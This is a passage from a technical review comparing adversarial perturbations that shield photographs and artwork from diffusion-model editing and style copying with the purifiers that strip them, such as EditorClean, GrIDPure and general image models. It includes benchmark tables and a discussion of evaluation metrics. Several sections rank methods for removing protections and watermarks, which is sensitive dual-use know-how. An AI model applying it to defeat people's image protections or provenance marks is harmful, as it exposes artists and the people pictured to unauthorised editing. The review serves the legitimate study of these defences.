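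Noisy upscaling adds random noise to a protected picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a model built to enlarge pictures. Glaze's developers had already tested JPEG compression followed by an upscaler and reported that Glaze still worked. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that the upscaler magnified the marks left by JPEG, but had learned to remove random noise because its training pictures contained it. Replacing the compression with random noise greatly weakened the protections. The paper also reports that Mist's developers had tested DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model, and that a newer one did much better. These experiments concern copying an artist's style by fine-tuning, but in editing too, a purifier may fail because the protection is strong or because the purifier is a poor choice.

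IMPRESS works differently, because it doesn't rely on noise to hide the perturbation. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, observed that a clean image changes little when a latent model encodes and decodes it, while a protected image comes back visibly different. Xu, Fang and colleagues later measured this on faces: the LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction was 0.03 for unprotected images and 0.12 for images protected with AdvDM. IMPRESS searches for an image y that reconstructs itself but still looks like the protected image x_p, by minimising

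‖y − D(E(y))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(y, x_p) − Δ, 0)

where E and D are the encoder and decoder, Δ is the visible change allowed and α sets the balance.

IMPRESS worked well against Glaze. When a model was trained on clean paintings, a classifier recognised the artist's style in 95% of its output. Glaze cut that to 43%. Compression brought it back up to 68%, and IMPRESS brought it up to 82%. The benefit was much smaller for direct editing. On 80 photographs protected with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, IMPRESS raised the PSNR between edits of protected and clean images from 14.2 to 15.6 decibels, and JPEG raised it to 15.5. The scores varied by about 2 decibels from image to image, so Cao and colleagues did not show that IMPRESS was better than compression for this task.

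### Six protections against two new purifiers

Zhao and colleagues ran the fullest test on direct editing in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026). They used the six protections they had computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 at ε = 16. The 2,100 editing tasks come from only 42 images, most of them celebrity portraits, each combined with ten instructions and five masks.

Zhao and colleagues built two purifiers, training both on ordinary pictures with added noise. Neither needed any protected images or knowledge of how the protections work:

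- VAE-Trans retrains the editing model's encoder to give a noisy picture the same latent as the clean one. The original decoder then turns the latent back into an image.
- EditorClean uses FLUX.1 Fill, a transformer made to fill in missing parts of pictures. The damaged picture occupies one half of a double image, and the model draws a clean copy in the other half.

EditorClean takes about a minute per image, compared with 3 minutes for GrIDPure and 12 for IMPRESS. An unauthorised editor only has to do this once per image, since the clean copy can be reused for any number of edits.

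The table gives the PSNR between edits of the purified images and edits of the clean originals, all made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A higher PSNR is better for the unauthorised editor.

| Protection | No purifier | JPEG | IMPRESS | GrIDPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 13.74 | 16.47 | 17.30 | 19.35 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.32 | 14.10 | 16.08 | 16.84 | 17.87 |
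| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 14.33 | 16.11 | 16.88 | 17.52 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 15.94 | 16.58 | 17.66 | 19.32 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 15.25 | 16.41 | 16.38 | 18.53 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.98 | 15.46 | 16.51 | 16.99 | 19.14 |
| Unprotected image | – | 22.23 | 20.79 | 16.61 | 17.55 | 19.58 |

EditorClean had the highest PSNR against every protection, with gains of 2.8 to 5.5 decibels. It also cut FID by 48% to 73%. Against AdvPaint, which disrupted editing most, FID fell from 78.75 to 21.07. The results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar.

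### Why 19.58 isn't the ceiling

Zhao and colleagues describe EditorClean's PSNR of 19.35 against AdvPaint as close to the "clean-image baseline" of 19.58. That baseline is the score of a clean image that has also gone through EditorClean. An untouched clean image, edited with the same seed, would reproduce the comparison picture exactly, so its PSNR would be infinite.

The comparison still separates two effects. The difference between 19.35 and 19.58 measures the perturbation's remaining effect after purification, which is almost nothing. The distance between 19.58 and a perfect match measures how much the purifier itself changes the edit. A clean image that has only gone through JPEG scores 22.23, so EditorClean changes the edit of a clean image more than compression does, with a mean squared difference about 84% larger.

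An edit can be different without being worse. Edits of clean images scored 0.107 on ImageReward, and passing the clean images through EditorClean first lowered this only to 0.063. AdvPaint reduced the score to −0.213, and EditorClean raised it to 0.054. By this measure, edits of purified images look nearly as good as normal ones, though neither ImageReward nor PSNR directly measures whether a face still belongs to the same person.

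GrIDPure scores 16.08 to 16.58 against the six protections, close to the 16.61 it gets on clean images (bottom row). It therefore seems to remove nearly all of the perturbation's effect, but it alters the picture so much that plain compression often gives a closer edit. Most of EditorClean's lead is also present on clean images, which have no perturbation to remove, although Zhao and colleagues attribute the lead to better removal, partly because EditorClean's transformer differs from the surrogate. GrIDPure's developers describe using a separate diffusion model that works on pixels, whereas Zhao and colleagues write that it relies on a model from the same family as the editing model.

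By contrast, EditorClean scored about 2 decibels lower on images protected with PhotoGuard and Mist than on clean images. This was a larger drop than GrIDPure's, so EditorClean probably left more of those perturbations behind. VAE-Trans also had a slightly better FID than EditorClean against PhotoGuard.

### When purification makes things worse

IMPRESS lowered PSNR against five of the six protections, and against all six it moved the image further from the clean original. For AdvPaint, the LPIPS distance from the original rose from 0.34 to 0.54.

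Zhao and colleagues attribute IMPRESS's poor results on protected images to excessive noise and to errors that accumulate as the image passes repeatedly through the encoder and decoder. Those errors should also affect clean images, yet IMPRESS did well on them, with a PSNR of 20.79. The perturbation probably misdirects the search. IMPRESS searches for an image that matches its own reconstruction, which it can reach either by removing the perturbation or by changing the picture until it resembles the wrong reconstruction. The second would make a protected image worse and leave a clean one almost unchanged, as happened here.

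This result conflicts with the small improvement that Cao and colleagues reported on PhotoGuard. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues tested PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, while Zhao and colleagues tested its encoder attack. Neither study supports using IMPRESS for direct editing when compression is available.

### Fainter perturbations and different amounts of noise

At ε = 8, EditorClean scored between 19.38 and 19.68 against all six protections, about the same as on clean images. By this measure, EditorClean removed the perturbations completely, and the only remaining degradation came from its own changes to the image.

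JPEG compression alone beat EditorClean in one case, scoring 20.31 decibels to 19.43 against DiffusionGuard. The two were almost level against AdvPaint, at 19.57 and 19.68, and EditorClean led by 0.3 to 1.4 decibels against the other four protections. When a perturbation is faint enough for a light treatment to remove most of it, a heavier one such as EditorClean mainly adds damage.

The same trade-off appears within EditorClean, which adds noise to the protected image before redrawing it. Zhao and colleagues tried four noise levels at ε = 16. The lowest level worked best against DiffusionGuard, with PSNR falling steadily from 19.55 to 18.59 as the noise increased. PSNR against PhotoGuard was only 16.79 at the lowest level but 18.31 at a higher one. The main results use one noise level for every protection, so they understate what someone could achieve by trying several.

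Mist behaved like PhotoGuard. Zhao and colleagues suggest that visibly stronger perturbations need more noise to remove, but AdvDM needed less noise than Mist even though it changed the image about as much, as measured by LPIPS. PhotoGuard's and Mist's perturbations may be harder to remove because both protections target the encoder, though two protections are too few to be sure.

### Protections computed on a transformer

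All of these perturbations were made for an older kind of model than the transformer in EditorClean. To test whether this difference explained EditorClean's success, Zhao and colleagues also ran it on images with perturbations they had computed against the transformer editor Step1X-Edit, then edited the resulting images with Step1X-Edit.

EditorClean raised PSNR from 20.13 to 22.57 against PhotoGuard, from 17.81 to 22.81 against AdvDM and from 17.74 to 22.95 against Mist, and it cut FID by more than half each time. JPEG compression did much worse. It barely changed PSNR against AdvDM and Mist, and it lowered PSNR to 16.85 against PhotoGuard, although FID improved. The results don't include scores for clean images given the same treatments, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the perturbation.

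Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a mismatch between two transformers is enough for purification to work. The experiment is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that a mismatch is necessary. Showing that would require testing a perturbation computed against EditorClean's own model. VAE-Trans, which comes from the same family as the surrogate, also removed most of the perturbations' effect in the main test, so retraining on noisy pictures may matter as much as using an unrelated model.

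### General-purpose models as purifiers

EditorClean needed a few hours of extra training. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* (February 2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues asked whether ordinary image-to-image models could remove protections with no extra training, given only a plain written request. Their eight case studies cover six protections. Several involve watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify where an image came from, and one involves a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator.

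| Case | What the protection does | Type of misuse | Result with general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UnGANable stops a GAN from altering faces | GAN | The GAN reproduced the right person in 78% of images, up from 0% |
| 2 | PRC marks generated images | Watermark removal | Detection fell from 100% to 26% |
| 3 | VINE marks existing images | Watermark removal | Detection fell from 100% to 88% |
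| 4 | SIREN reveals which pictures someone used for fine-tuning | Diffusion fine-tuning | Detection fell from 100% to 2% |
| 5 | Mist prevents style copying | Diffusion fine-tuning | A classifier placed the style in its top three guesses for 75% of outputs, up from 1% |
| 6 and 7 | Mist prevents a model from learning a concept | Diffusion, by textual inversion | People rated the outputs |
| 8 | Tree-Ring marks generated images | Watermark removal | Detection fell from 100% to 68% |

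Only cases 4 to 7 concern the misuse of diffusion models, and SIREN traces that misuse without preventing it. None of the eight cases tests direct editing of a protected photograph. The study is strong evidence that general models can remove many kinds of faint signal, but weaker evidence about how well someone could then edit the picture.

Cases 5 to 8 compare general models with specialised removal methods. Case 5 compares FLUX.1 with INSIGHT, which adjusts a protected picture to match a photograph taken of it. The classifier's top three predictions included Van Gogh's style for 48% of outputs after INSIGHT and 75% after FLUX.1. However, the training set had only 19 paintings, and the style was the top prediction for just 4% of outputs even after FLUX.1. The specialised methods in cases 6 and 7 were noisy upscaling and LightShed, a tool that learns to extract perturbations.

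In case 8, the rival method, UnMarker, left watermark detection at 96% in one version, compared with 68% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When both methods also cropped the image, detection fell to 18% with UnMarker and 56% with GPT-4o. A specialised method can therefore still outperform general models if it exploits a weakness of a particular protection. In case 3, trimming a very thin border removed almost all of a watermark that the general models had hardly touched, because the signal was concentrated at the edges.

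Pleimling and colleagues also gave the general models an advantage by trying eight written requests for each of the first four cases and reporting the best result. In case 1, the success rate of Stable Diffusion 3 ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the request, with an average of 69%. Simple smoothing achieved 63% and DiffPure 48%, so the model's lead over smoothing was 15 percentage points with the best request but 6 on average.

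### Do stronger models remove more?

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protections. The oldest model they tested, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was the weakest in each of the first four cases. It left detection of the PRC watermark at 88%, while FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 reduced it to about 26%.

The order is less clear among the newer models. Stable Diffusion XL, the oldest of the three, removed both the PRC watermark and SIREN's signal completely. It also changed the pictures more, with a PSNR of 24 decibels between the watermarked and cleaned images, compared with 28 for FLUX.1. The newer models have therefore improved partly by keeping more of the image while removing a similar amount of the signal, and that may be the more valuable improvement for someone editing a particular photograph.

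GPT-4o did better than FLUX.1 in case 8, where FLUX.1 left detection at 79%. In case 2, Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o on 100 images where FLUX.1 had failed, and overall detection fell to 6%. Retrying only the failures could not have raised the detection rate, so that figure isn't a fair comparison of the two models. GPT-4o also redraws more freely. In one example it replaced a white tiger wearing a crown with a slightly different one. That would be good enough for copying a style, but a portrait redrawn as freely could show a different person, even if the image had no visible flaws.

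Pleimling and colleagues appear to contradict Xue and Chen. They find that latent models remove protections better than DiffPure, which works on pixels, while Xue and Chen found that a latent purifier did nothing and a pixel-space one worked best. But neither comparison isolates the effect of working on pixels or latents. Xue and Chen's perturbations targeted latent models, and their best pixel-space model had far more training data than the one behind GrIDPure. Pleimling and colleagues compared recent latent models with an older pixel-space one, and DiffPure still beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in cases 2 and 4. A purifier's quality, and whether the perturbation is also effective against it, probably matter more than whether it works on pixels or latents.

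A general model that can accurately redraw a protected photograph has evidently processed it correctly, and many such models can also make the edit. For direct editing, purification therefore helps mainly when the unauthorised editor prefers a model that the perturbation still disrupts, for example because that model runs at home without restrictions.

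## Experiments with protections made to withstand countermeasures

Compression and purification defeated perturbations that mostly weren't designed to survive changes to the image before editing. A protector can instead account for likely countermeasures when computing the perturbation. In the best recent tests, this worked well against ordinary transforms but made the perturbation more visible. It has worked much less well against purifiers.

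### Averaging over transformed copies

Grebe and colleagues hardened VETO with EOT, which optimises a perturbation to work on average over many transformed copies of an image. Each search step uses five versions of the protected image: an unaltered one, a crop, a resized copy, a rotated copy and a JPEG. The method calculates a gradient for each version with respect to the original pixels, then updates the perturbation using the average gradient. The strength of each transform changes at every step to avoid producing a perturbation that suits only one angle or compression level.

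The table shows relative ESR on FLUX.2, first without EOT and then with it. The last row gives the LPIPS distance between the protected image and the original.

| Treatment before editing | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Crop | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.30 | 0.74 → 0.10 |
| Resizing down and up | 0.93 → 0.47 | 0.91 → 0.09 | 0.79 → 0.02 |
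| Rotation | 0.95 → 0.59 | 0.89 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.11 |
| JPEG | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.49 | 0.87 → 0.10 |
| JPEG, then resizing | 1.02 → 0.93 | 0.99 → 0.55 | 0.91 → 0.16 |
| GrIDPure | 0.98 → 1.01 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.53 |
| Visible distortion (LPIPS) | 0.054 → 0.064 | 0.167 → 0.190 | 0.382 → 0.420 |

At ε = 8, nine in ten of the edits that would normally succeed still did so after resizing when the protection was made without EOT, compared with one in ten when it was made with EOT. With EOT, about half still succeeded after JPEG compression. EOT made no clear difference at this budget against GrIDPure, which rebuilds the image with a diffusion model. The share of edits that succeeded fell from 0.98 to 0.94, which could easily be due to chance.

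Resizing was probably the easiest transform to plan for, because coarser patterns can survive it. To withstand cropping and rotation, the perturbation also has to work in many positions on the encoder's grid.

EOT weakens the protection most clearly at ε = 4. On protected images that were not transformed, relative ESR rose from 0.04 to 0.26, or from about 10 successful edits in 300 tasks to 63. With such a small budget, a perturbation that has to work on five versions of an image works less well on each of them. The protection did survive cropping and rotation somewhat better, but JPEG followed by resizing, which is meant to imitate posting on social media, still let through 93% of edits. EOT at this budget therefore probably does little to protect pictures posted there.

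At ε = 16, EOT held relative ESR to between 0.02 and 0.11 after any single transform. It also lowered relative ESR after GrIDPure to 0.53, although the search had not included a purifier. Patterns strong and coarse enough to survive compression are presumably harder for GrIDPure's light noise to hide. But the visible distortion reached 0.42, nearly eight times that of ordinary VETO at ε = 4.

All the test strengths were within the range that EOT sampled, and those for cropping and resizing were towards the mild end. An unauthorised editor can go outside that range, which would probably weaken the protection, as it did in Lin and colleagues' compression tests.

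DeContext also improved with EOT, but how it compares with VETO depends on whether they are judged by the average or the worst case. Grebe and colleagues point out that VETO at ε = 8 has a lower mean relative ESR over the four single transforms than DeContext at ε = 32 (0.31 against 0.41), with less distortion. If the mean also includes GrIDPure and the combination of JPEG and resizing, the two are almost level, at 0.45 for VETO and 0.47 for DeContext. An editor who can choose the treatment would choose GrIDPure against either protection, and it lets through 94% of edits against VETO but 67% against DeContext. DeContext is therefore better in the worst case, although its perturbation is more visible.

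An earlier attempt at EOT achieved very little. Zhao, Duan and colleagues added it to AdvDM and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected photographs of faces. A high FID means that the protection worked. Without transforms, protected photographs gave an FID of 425 and unprotected ones gave 120. After JPEG compression, protected photographs scored 130 without EOT and 137 with it. After blurring, they scored 119 without EOT and 126 with it. The researchers concluded that it may be difficult to make such protections withstand ordinary transforms.

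Their method may partly explain the early failure of EOT. Their printed formula applies the transform to the encoder's output, whereas JPEG and blur act on the pixels. If the experiment followed the formula, the search never included the operations that the perturbation had to survive. Grebe and colleagues ran real JPEG compression on the image at every step and approximated only its gradient. They also used a different model and tested editing instead of fine-tuning, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. The comparison does show that the early failure wasn't a general limit on EOT.

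### One perturbation for two editing models

A protector can average over editing models in much the same way. Grebe and colleagues computed a single perturbation against FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit by combining the gradients g₁ and g₂ from the two models:

g = ½ · ( g₁ ÷ mean|g₁| + g₂ ÷ mean|g₂| )

Dividing each gradient by its average size gives the models equal weight. Otherwise, the model with the larger gradients would dominate the search, and the perturbation might barely affect the other.

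After 200 search steps at ε = 12, FLUX.2 succeeded on 1.67% of the 300 tasks and FIBO-Edit on 7.67%, compared with 81% and 58% on unprotected images. At ε = 8, the result for FLUX.2 was the same, but FIBO-Edit succeeded on 20.33%. Doubling the steps to 400 made little difference at either value of ε, so the limit seems to be the size of the perturbation rather than the length of the search.

The joint perturbation did no worse on FIBO-Edit than one made for that model alone, which left a success rate of 10% at ε = 12 after 100 steps. In the toy game with invented numbers, covering a second model made the protector do 25 percentage points worse on the first, but in this experiment the two models' weaknesses hardly seem to conflict. Covering both does make the image look worse, because the less vulnerable model determines the perturbation budget. VETO needs only ε = 4 to stop most edits on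 FLUX.2, with a distortion of 0.054, while covering FIBO-Edit as well raised the distortion to 0.263.

The protector knew both models in advance, and Grebe and colleagues didn't test the joint perturbation on a third model family or after any transform. The perturbation addresses an editor's switch between those two models, but not a switch to a later one.

The search requires expensive hardware but not much time. On FLUX.2 alone, 100 steps of VETO took 70 seconds on a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The joint search uses two of these processors, one for each model. Grebe and colleagues don't report how long it takes, but at the same speed, 200 steps on FLUX.2 alone would take a little over two minutes. With EOT, using five versions of the image on each of two models would require ten gradient calculations where ordinary VETO needs one, and each further model would add five.

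### Shaping the perturbation's frequencies

With EOT, the search determines which patterns survive. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) instead choose them in advance. They argue that a purifier produces a plausible image close to its input, so if the protected image is at least as plausible as the original, the purifier should not move it back towards the original.

The researchers judged plausibility by the image's power spectrum, which shows how much of the picture is coarse patterns and how much is fine ones. In natural photographs, power falls steeply as patterns become finer. They found that AdvDM, Mist, PhotoGuard and a related method, SDS, add too much fine detail, which stands out in the spectrum even when people can't see it in the picture.

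BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation, but not the photograph. A separate model outlines the regions of the image, such as an animal and the grass behind it, and each region gets its own amount of blur:

protected image = x + Σ_r M_r · blur(δ; σ_r)

M_r selects region r, and σ_r is the width of the blur there. A textured region can hide finer patterns than a smooth one. The computer first chooses the widths using random noise in place of δ, so as to minimise the largest gap between the two spectra:

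max_b | log( S_b(protected) ÷ S_b(original) ) |

where S_b is the average power in frequency band b. It then fixes the widths and searches for δ, combining PhotoGuard's encoder target with a penalty for the same gap. The whole process took 31 seconds per image, against 9 for PhotoGuard.

Kim and colleagues tested it against seven treatments: JPEG, JPEG followed by upscaling, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure, GrIDPure and PDM-Pure. They scored each image under each treatment and kept the score that was worst for the protector, much as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Because FID describes a whole set of images rather than a single one, they reported the lowest FID that any one treatment gave for the set.

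The table gives the FID between edits of protected images and edits of the originals, for 80 images protected at ε = 16 and edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Higher scores mean better protection. The middle column is the mean of seven scores that Kim and colleagues report separately.

| Protection | No purifier | Mean over seven purifiers | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 256 | 141 | 98 |
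| Mist | 234 | 135 | 91 |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 124 | 92 |
| SDS | 189 | 114 | 91 |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 123 | 108 |

Of the five protections, BlurGuard has the highest minimum score across treatments but only the fourth-highest mean. The older protections score very well against treatments that work poorly on them, such as IMPRESS, which raises their means. An editor who can see the results would not use IMPRESS, so the minimum score better indicates what a determined person could achieve.

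Kim and colleagues emphasise that BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect after purification, while the other methods keep between 38% and 48%. This comparison overstates BlurGuard's advantage because BlurGuard disrupts edits far less than they do before purification. Its lead after purification is only about 10%. At ε = 8 it barely leads AdvDM (84 against 83), although it changes the image less.

BlurGuard's results are much stronger for inpainting, where the model repaints everything outside a mask. On 80 photographs of people, its lowest score was 163, compared with 105 to 134 for five rival methods. Its mean score over the seven purifiers was also higher, at 172 compared with 129 to 148.

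Some of BlurGuard's scores rose after purification. In the first test, PDM-Pure raised its FID from 116 to 149. Kim and colleagues suggest that purifiers that suppress fine detail push an image with a coarse perturbation further from the original. The purifier's own damage to the image may also have raised the scores, and the comparison has no scores for purified unprotected images to rule this out.

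The experiments support BlurGuard's method better than its theory. Removing the blur but keeping the spectrum penalty cut the lowest score to 66, well below PhotoGuard's 92. Keeping the blur but dropping the penalty from the search for δ raised the lowest score to 114, though the protected image looked noticeably less like the original. So the blur seems to provide the resistance, while the penalty mainly keeps the perturbation inconspicuous. This fits what JPEG and resizing do to fine patterns, and it doesn't depend on the theory that a purifier can't improve on a plausible image.

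The blur also works with other objectives. It raised Mist's lowest score from 91 to 138, higher than BlurGuard's usual version achieved, but raised AdvDM's only from 98 to 102.

### An outside test of BlurGuard

The seven treatments in the BlurGuard study do not include cropping or rotation. Grebe and colleagues tested both when they applied BlurGuard's method to VETO on FLUX.2. At ε = 8, the method lowered relative ESR from 0.91 to 0.09 after resizing, the same as EOT, but only from 0.89 to 0.76 after cropping and from 0.89 to 0.77 after rotation. A blurred perturbation loses little when resizing removes fine detail, but BlurGuard's search does nothing to make the pattern withstand a shift.

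JPEG compression also remained a problem, with a relative ESR of 0.87. It can round away a weak coarse pattern as well as a fine one, which may be why the blur helped so little. After GrIDPure, BlurGuard and EOT both had a relative ESR of 0.94 at ε = 8. At ε = 16, the figure was 0.65 for BlurGuard and 0.53 for EOT.

Adding BlurGuard to DeContext weakened the protection. Relative ESR on untouched images rose from 0.39 to 0.88, while visible distortion fell from 0.223 to 0.053. The blur had evidently removed most of the perturbation, including the part that stopped the edits.

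These results may understate what BlurGuard can do, because Grebe and colleagues' version follows only the sign of the gradient at each step. Kim and colleagues found that this usual method adds noise once the blur has altered the gradient, so they scale the whole gradient instead. Even so, Grebe and colleagues' measure counts successful edits and corrects for the damage that each treatment does, which makes it better evidence than FID from Stable Diffusion 1.4 about crops, rotation and GrIDPure on a modern editor.

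Kim and colleagues' results agree with the finding on resizing. For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, much smaller than the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 was mainly trained on, BlurGuard's lowest FID was 155, while the four older protections scored between 71 and 118. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to resampling, which weakened the older protections much more.

### Aiming at the purifier

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, consider people who purify photographs before fine-tuning a model on them. In principle, the protector could search for a perturbation that still spoils the fine-tuning after purification, but this requires computing gradients through every step of the purifier as well as the model, which takes a lot of memory and time.

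Yang and colleagues see two ways to simplify the problem. The protector can try to make the purifier leave the image unchanged, so that an ordinary protection survives, or make the purifier's output as different from its input as possible. They chose the second, partly because purifiers are random. When they purified clean and protected images repeatedly, the outputs varied by far more than the original difference between the clean and protected images. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values is therefore unlikely to survive purification.

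Attacking the purifier directly is also difficult, for three reasons that they examined in small experiments:

- A purifier that works on pixels has no encoder, which is the most vulnerable part of Stable Diffusion. When the researchers attacked Stable Diffusion's latents without using the encoder's gradients, the attack lost most of its effect.
- Nobody retrains the purifier on the protected images, so the perturbation can't corrupt what the model has learned.
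- The purifier adds only a little noise, so the layout of the picture and the shape of the face are already settled when it starts removing that noise.

The last point means that a perturbation can spoil texture but can hardly change the structure of the picture. Their method, AntiPure, accepts this. It raises the purifier's ordinary training loss and adds two further aims. One strengthens the fine detail in each small patch of the image that the purifier predicts, which leaves a faint grid. The other tries to confuse the purifier about how much noise it has to remove, by minimising

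‖ n_θ(x_t, t′) − n_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

where t is the true noise level and t′ is a wrong one. If the network predicts nearly the same noise for both, it can't adjust its cleaning to the level it is at.

Yang and colleagues heavily purified protected photographs with GrIDPure, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth, and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person. Lower similarity means better protection. On one set of photographs, similarity was 0.548 for AntiPure and between 0.592 and 0.605 for four older protections. AntiPure had a similar lead when they fine-tuned with LoRA. The faces remained recognisable, and the researchers say that AntiPure may not distort a person's identity. They expect it to leave enough artefacts for people to tell that a picture is fake.

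The amount of purification makes a large difference. The next table compares AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth on a second set of photographs. Similarity is measured against the real face, so the protector wants low similarity and high FID. For unprotected photographs without purification, similarity was 0.694 and FID was 37.

| Purification, relative to the lightest | Anti-DreamBooth: similarity | AntiPure: similarity | Anti-DreamBooth: FID | AntiPure: FID |
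|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.602 | 0.636 | 125 | 54 |
| 2× | 0.635 | 0.627 | 85 | 60 |
| 3× | 0.647 | 0.608 | 81 | 69 |
| 4× | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77 | 78 |

Purification gradually removes Anti-DreamBooth's perturbation but makes AntiPure's more effective, because each extra round passes through the model AntiPure was designed to disrupt. The main comparison used the heaviest purification setting, where AntiPure performs best relative to Anti-DreamBooth. Someone who can choose the amount would purify lightly against AntiPure and heavily against Anti-DreamBooth. When each protection faces the amount that weakens it most, AntiPure is only slightly better on facial similarity (0.636 against 0.647, lower is better) and clearly worse on FID (54 against 77, higher is better).

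Purification itself may also account for some of the difference from unprotected photographs, since this comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs that went through GrIDPure.

All this evidence comes from AntiPure's own developers and concerns fine-tuning. They call the method diagnostic, meaning that it probes purifiers' weaknesses. The version they describe needs full access to the purifier. A direct edit might amplify the grid pattern less than fine-tuning does. It might also leave the pattern visible, which would help people recognise the result as a fake but wouldn't prevent the edit.

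### Building the remover into the search

Pleimling and colleagues tried to defend two of the protections they had broken, UnGANable and SIREN, against their own removal method. After each step of UnGANable's search, they cleaned the image with Stable Diffusion XL, so that the next step would start from the cleaned image.

The experiment used 17 images on which the remover had worked before. The remover still worked on 83% of them, so the new search protected only about three. With a sample this small, the true share of images that such a search would protect could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. Removal also involves random noise, so a second attempt might have failed on some of those three images even without the new search.

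Building the remover into SIREN's search didn't help at all. Detection of its signal was at 99% before removal and 0% after it.

Neither protection guards against diffusion editing, but both searches failed when they included the remover. UnGANable's search is meant to increase a loss, which rose steadily without the remover but levelled off after four steps with it, barely exceeding 0.11. SIREN's search behaved similarly. Pleimling and colleagues infer that the remover destabilises the search, and conclude that perturbations able to resist general image models are hard to make. They recommend looking for coarser perturbations, as BlurGuard had already done.

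### Poor searches and impossible ones

A loss that stops rising has two possible explanations. The search may be following bad gradients, or no perturbation within the budget may survive the remover. The second would certainly be true if a purifier P satisfied

P(x + δ) = P(x) for every δ within the budget ε

because the editing model would then receive the same picture whether or not the owner had protected it. No amount of computing could get around this. Real purifiers only come close to it, and they come closer as they add more noise and redraw more of the image.

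In UnGANable's case, a poor search seems the likelier explanation. Cleaning the image after each step can undo that step's progress, whereas EOT keeps the perturbation and averages gradients over several altered copies. Raising the perturbation budget ε would be a useful check. With a large enough ε, the protector could replace the whole picture, so a protection certainly exists and a search that still makes no progress must be faulty.

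The evidence also suggests that resistance to ordinary transforms depends on how the protective perturbation is searched for. EOT hardly helped AdvDM, but with VETO it reduced edits after JPEG compression by about half at ε = 8 and by almost nine tenths at ε = 16. The remaining limit is how much visible change the owner will accept.

Purifiers are harder to withstand, though they don't remove every perturbation completely. Zhao, Duan and colleagues cite several studies in which perturbations designed with DiffPure in mind greatly reduced its effectiveness at protecting classifiers. Ruining an edit is harder than changing a classifier's answer, because enough damage has to remain in the cleaned picture. VETO with EOT, which had no purifier in its search, still ruined edits after purification on nearly half of the relevant tasks at ε = 16, but on none at ε = 4. A search that included GrIDPure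 and used good gradients might do better at ε = 8, but none of these experiments tested that for direct editing.

Even if a search finds no perturbation that defeats the known purifiers, it could find one that survives light purification. The unauthorised editor would then have to add more noise and lose more of the face. Relative ESR doesn't measure that loss.

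## What human raters see and what automatic scores miss

Many scores in these experiments compare an edit of the protected image with an edit of the original, using the same instruction and seed for both. A large difference counts as protection. But most instructions allow many good results, so a different edit may serve the unauthorised editor just as well.

### Distance from a single clean edit

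*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman's portrait edited with the instruction "make her a witch". The model gave the unprotected portrait heavy witch make-up, but when it edited two protected versions, it added features such as a pointed hat instead. Both protections failed, because both edits still showed the woman as a witch. Compared with the unprotected edit, however, the two had PSNRs of 14.50 and 21.32 decibels, so the mean squared difference was almost five times as large for the first. This would usually be taken to mean that the first protection was much stronger.

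Even with the same seed, a small change to the input can lead the model to a different but equally valid edit, so a difference between the edits of the protected and unprotected images doesn't by itself show that the protection worked. A useful comparison would be the distance between two edits of the unprotected image made with different seeds. If the protected image's edit is no further than that from the unprotected image's edit, the score is no evidence of protection.

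The practice is still common. *SPIN* (2026) reports five distances of this kind, and *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) defines protection by two of them.

Scores that compare the edit with the text can also favour the wrong image. Dong and colleagues show an unedited photo that had a higher CLIP score for a description of someone wearing a crown than an edit that had added the crown. *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares three results of a request for pink hair. The best, which kept the person's face, had a CLIP score of 0.091, while the worst, which had stronger pink but had lost the face, scored 0.118.

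Wang and colleagues argue that a successful edit has to follow the instruction and leave everything else intact, including the person's identity. Their protection, FaceLock, lets the edit go ahead but is designed to change the face. One early version cut the similarity measured by a face recognition model from 0.972 to 0.273, yet the person in the edited picture still looked like the original. They had optimised the perturbation against that same model, so the low score showed mainly that the optimisation had worked on that model.

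Dong and colleagues propose counting an edit as blocked if it doesn't match the instruction or has serious visual flaws, with a multimodal language model as the judge. This is close to the reverse of edit success rate (ESR), but it doesn't account for whether the edit still shows the same person. A flawless picture of the wrong woman dressed as a witch would count as a failed protection, even though it is a good outcome for the woman in the original photo.

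### Edits that follow the instruction more closely

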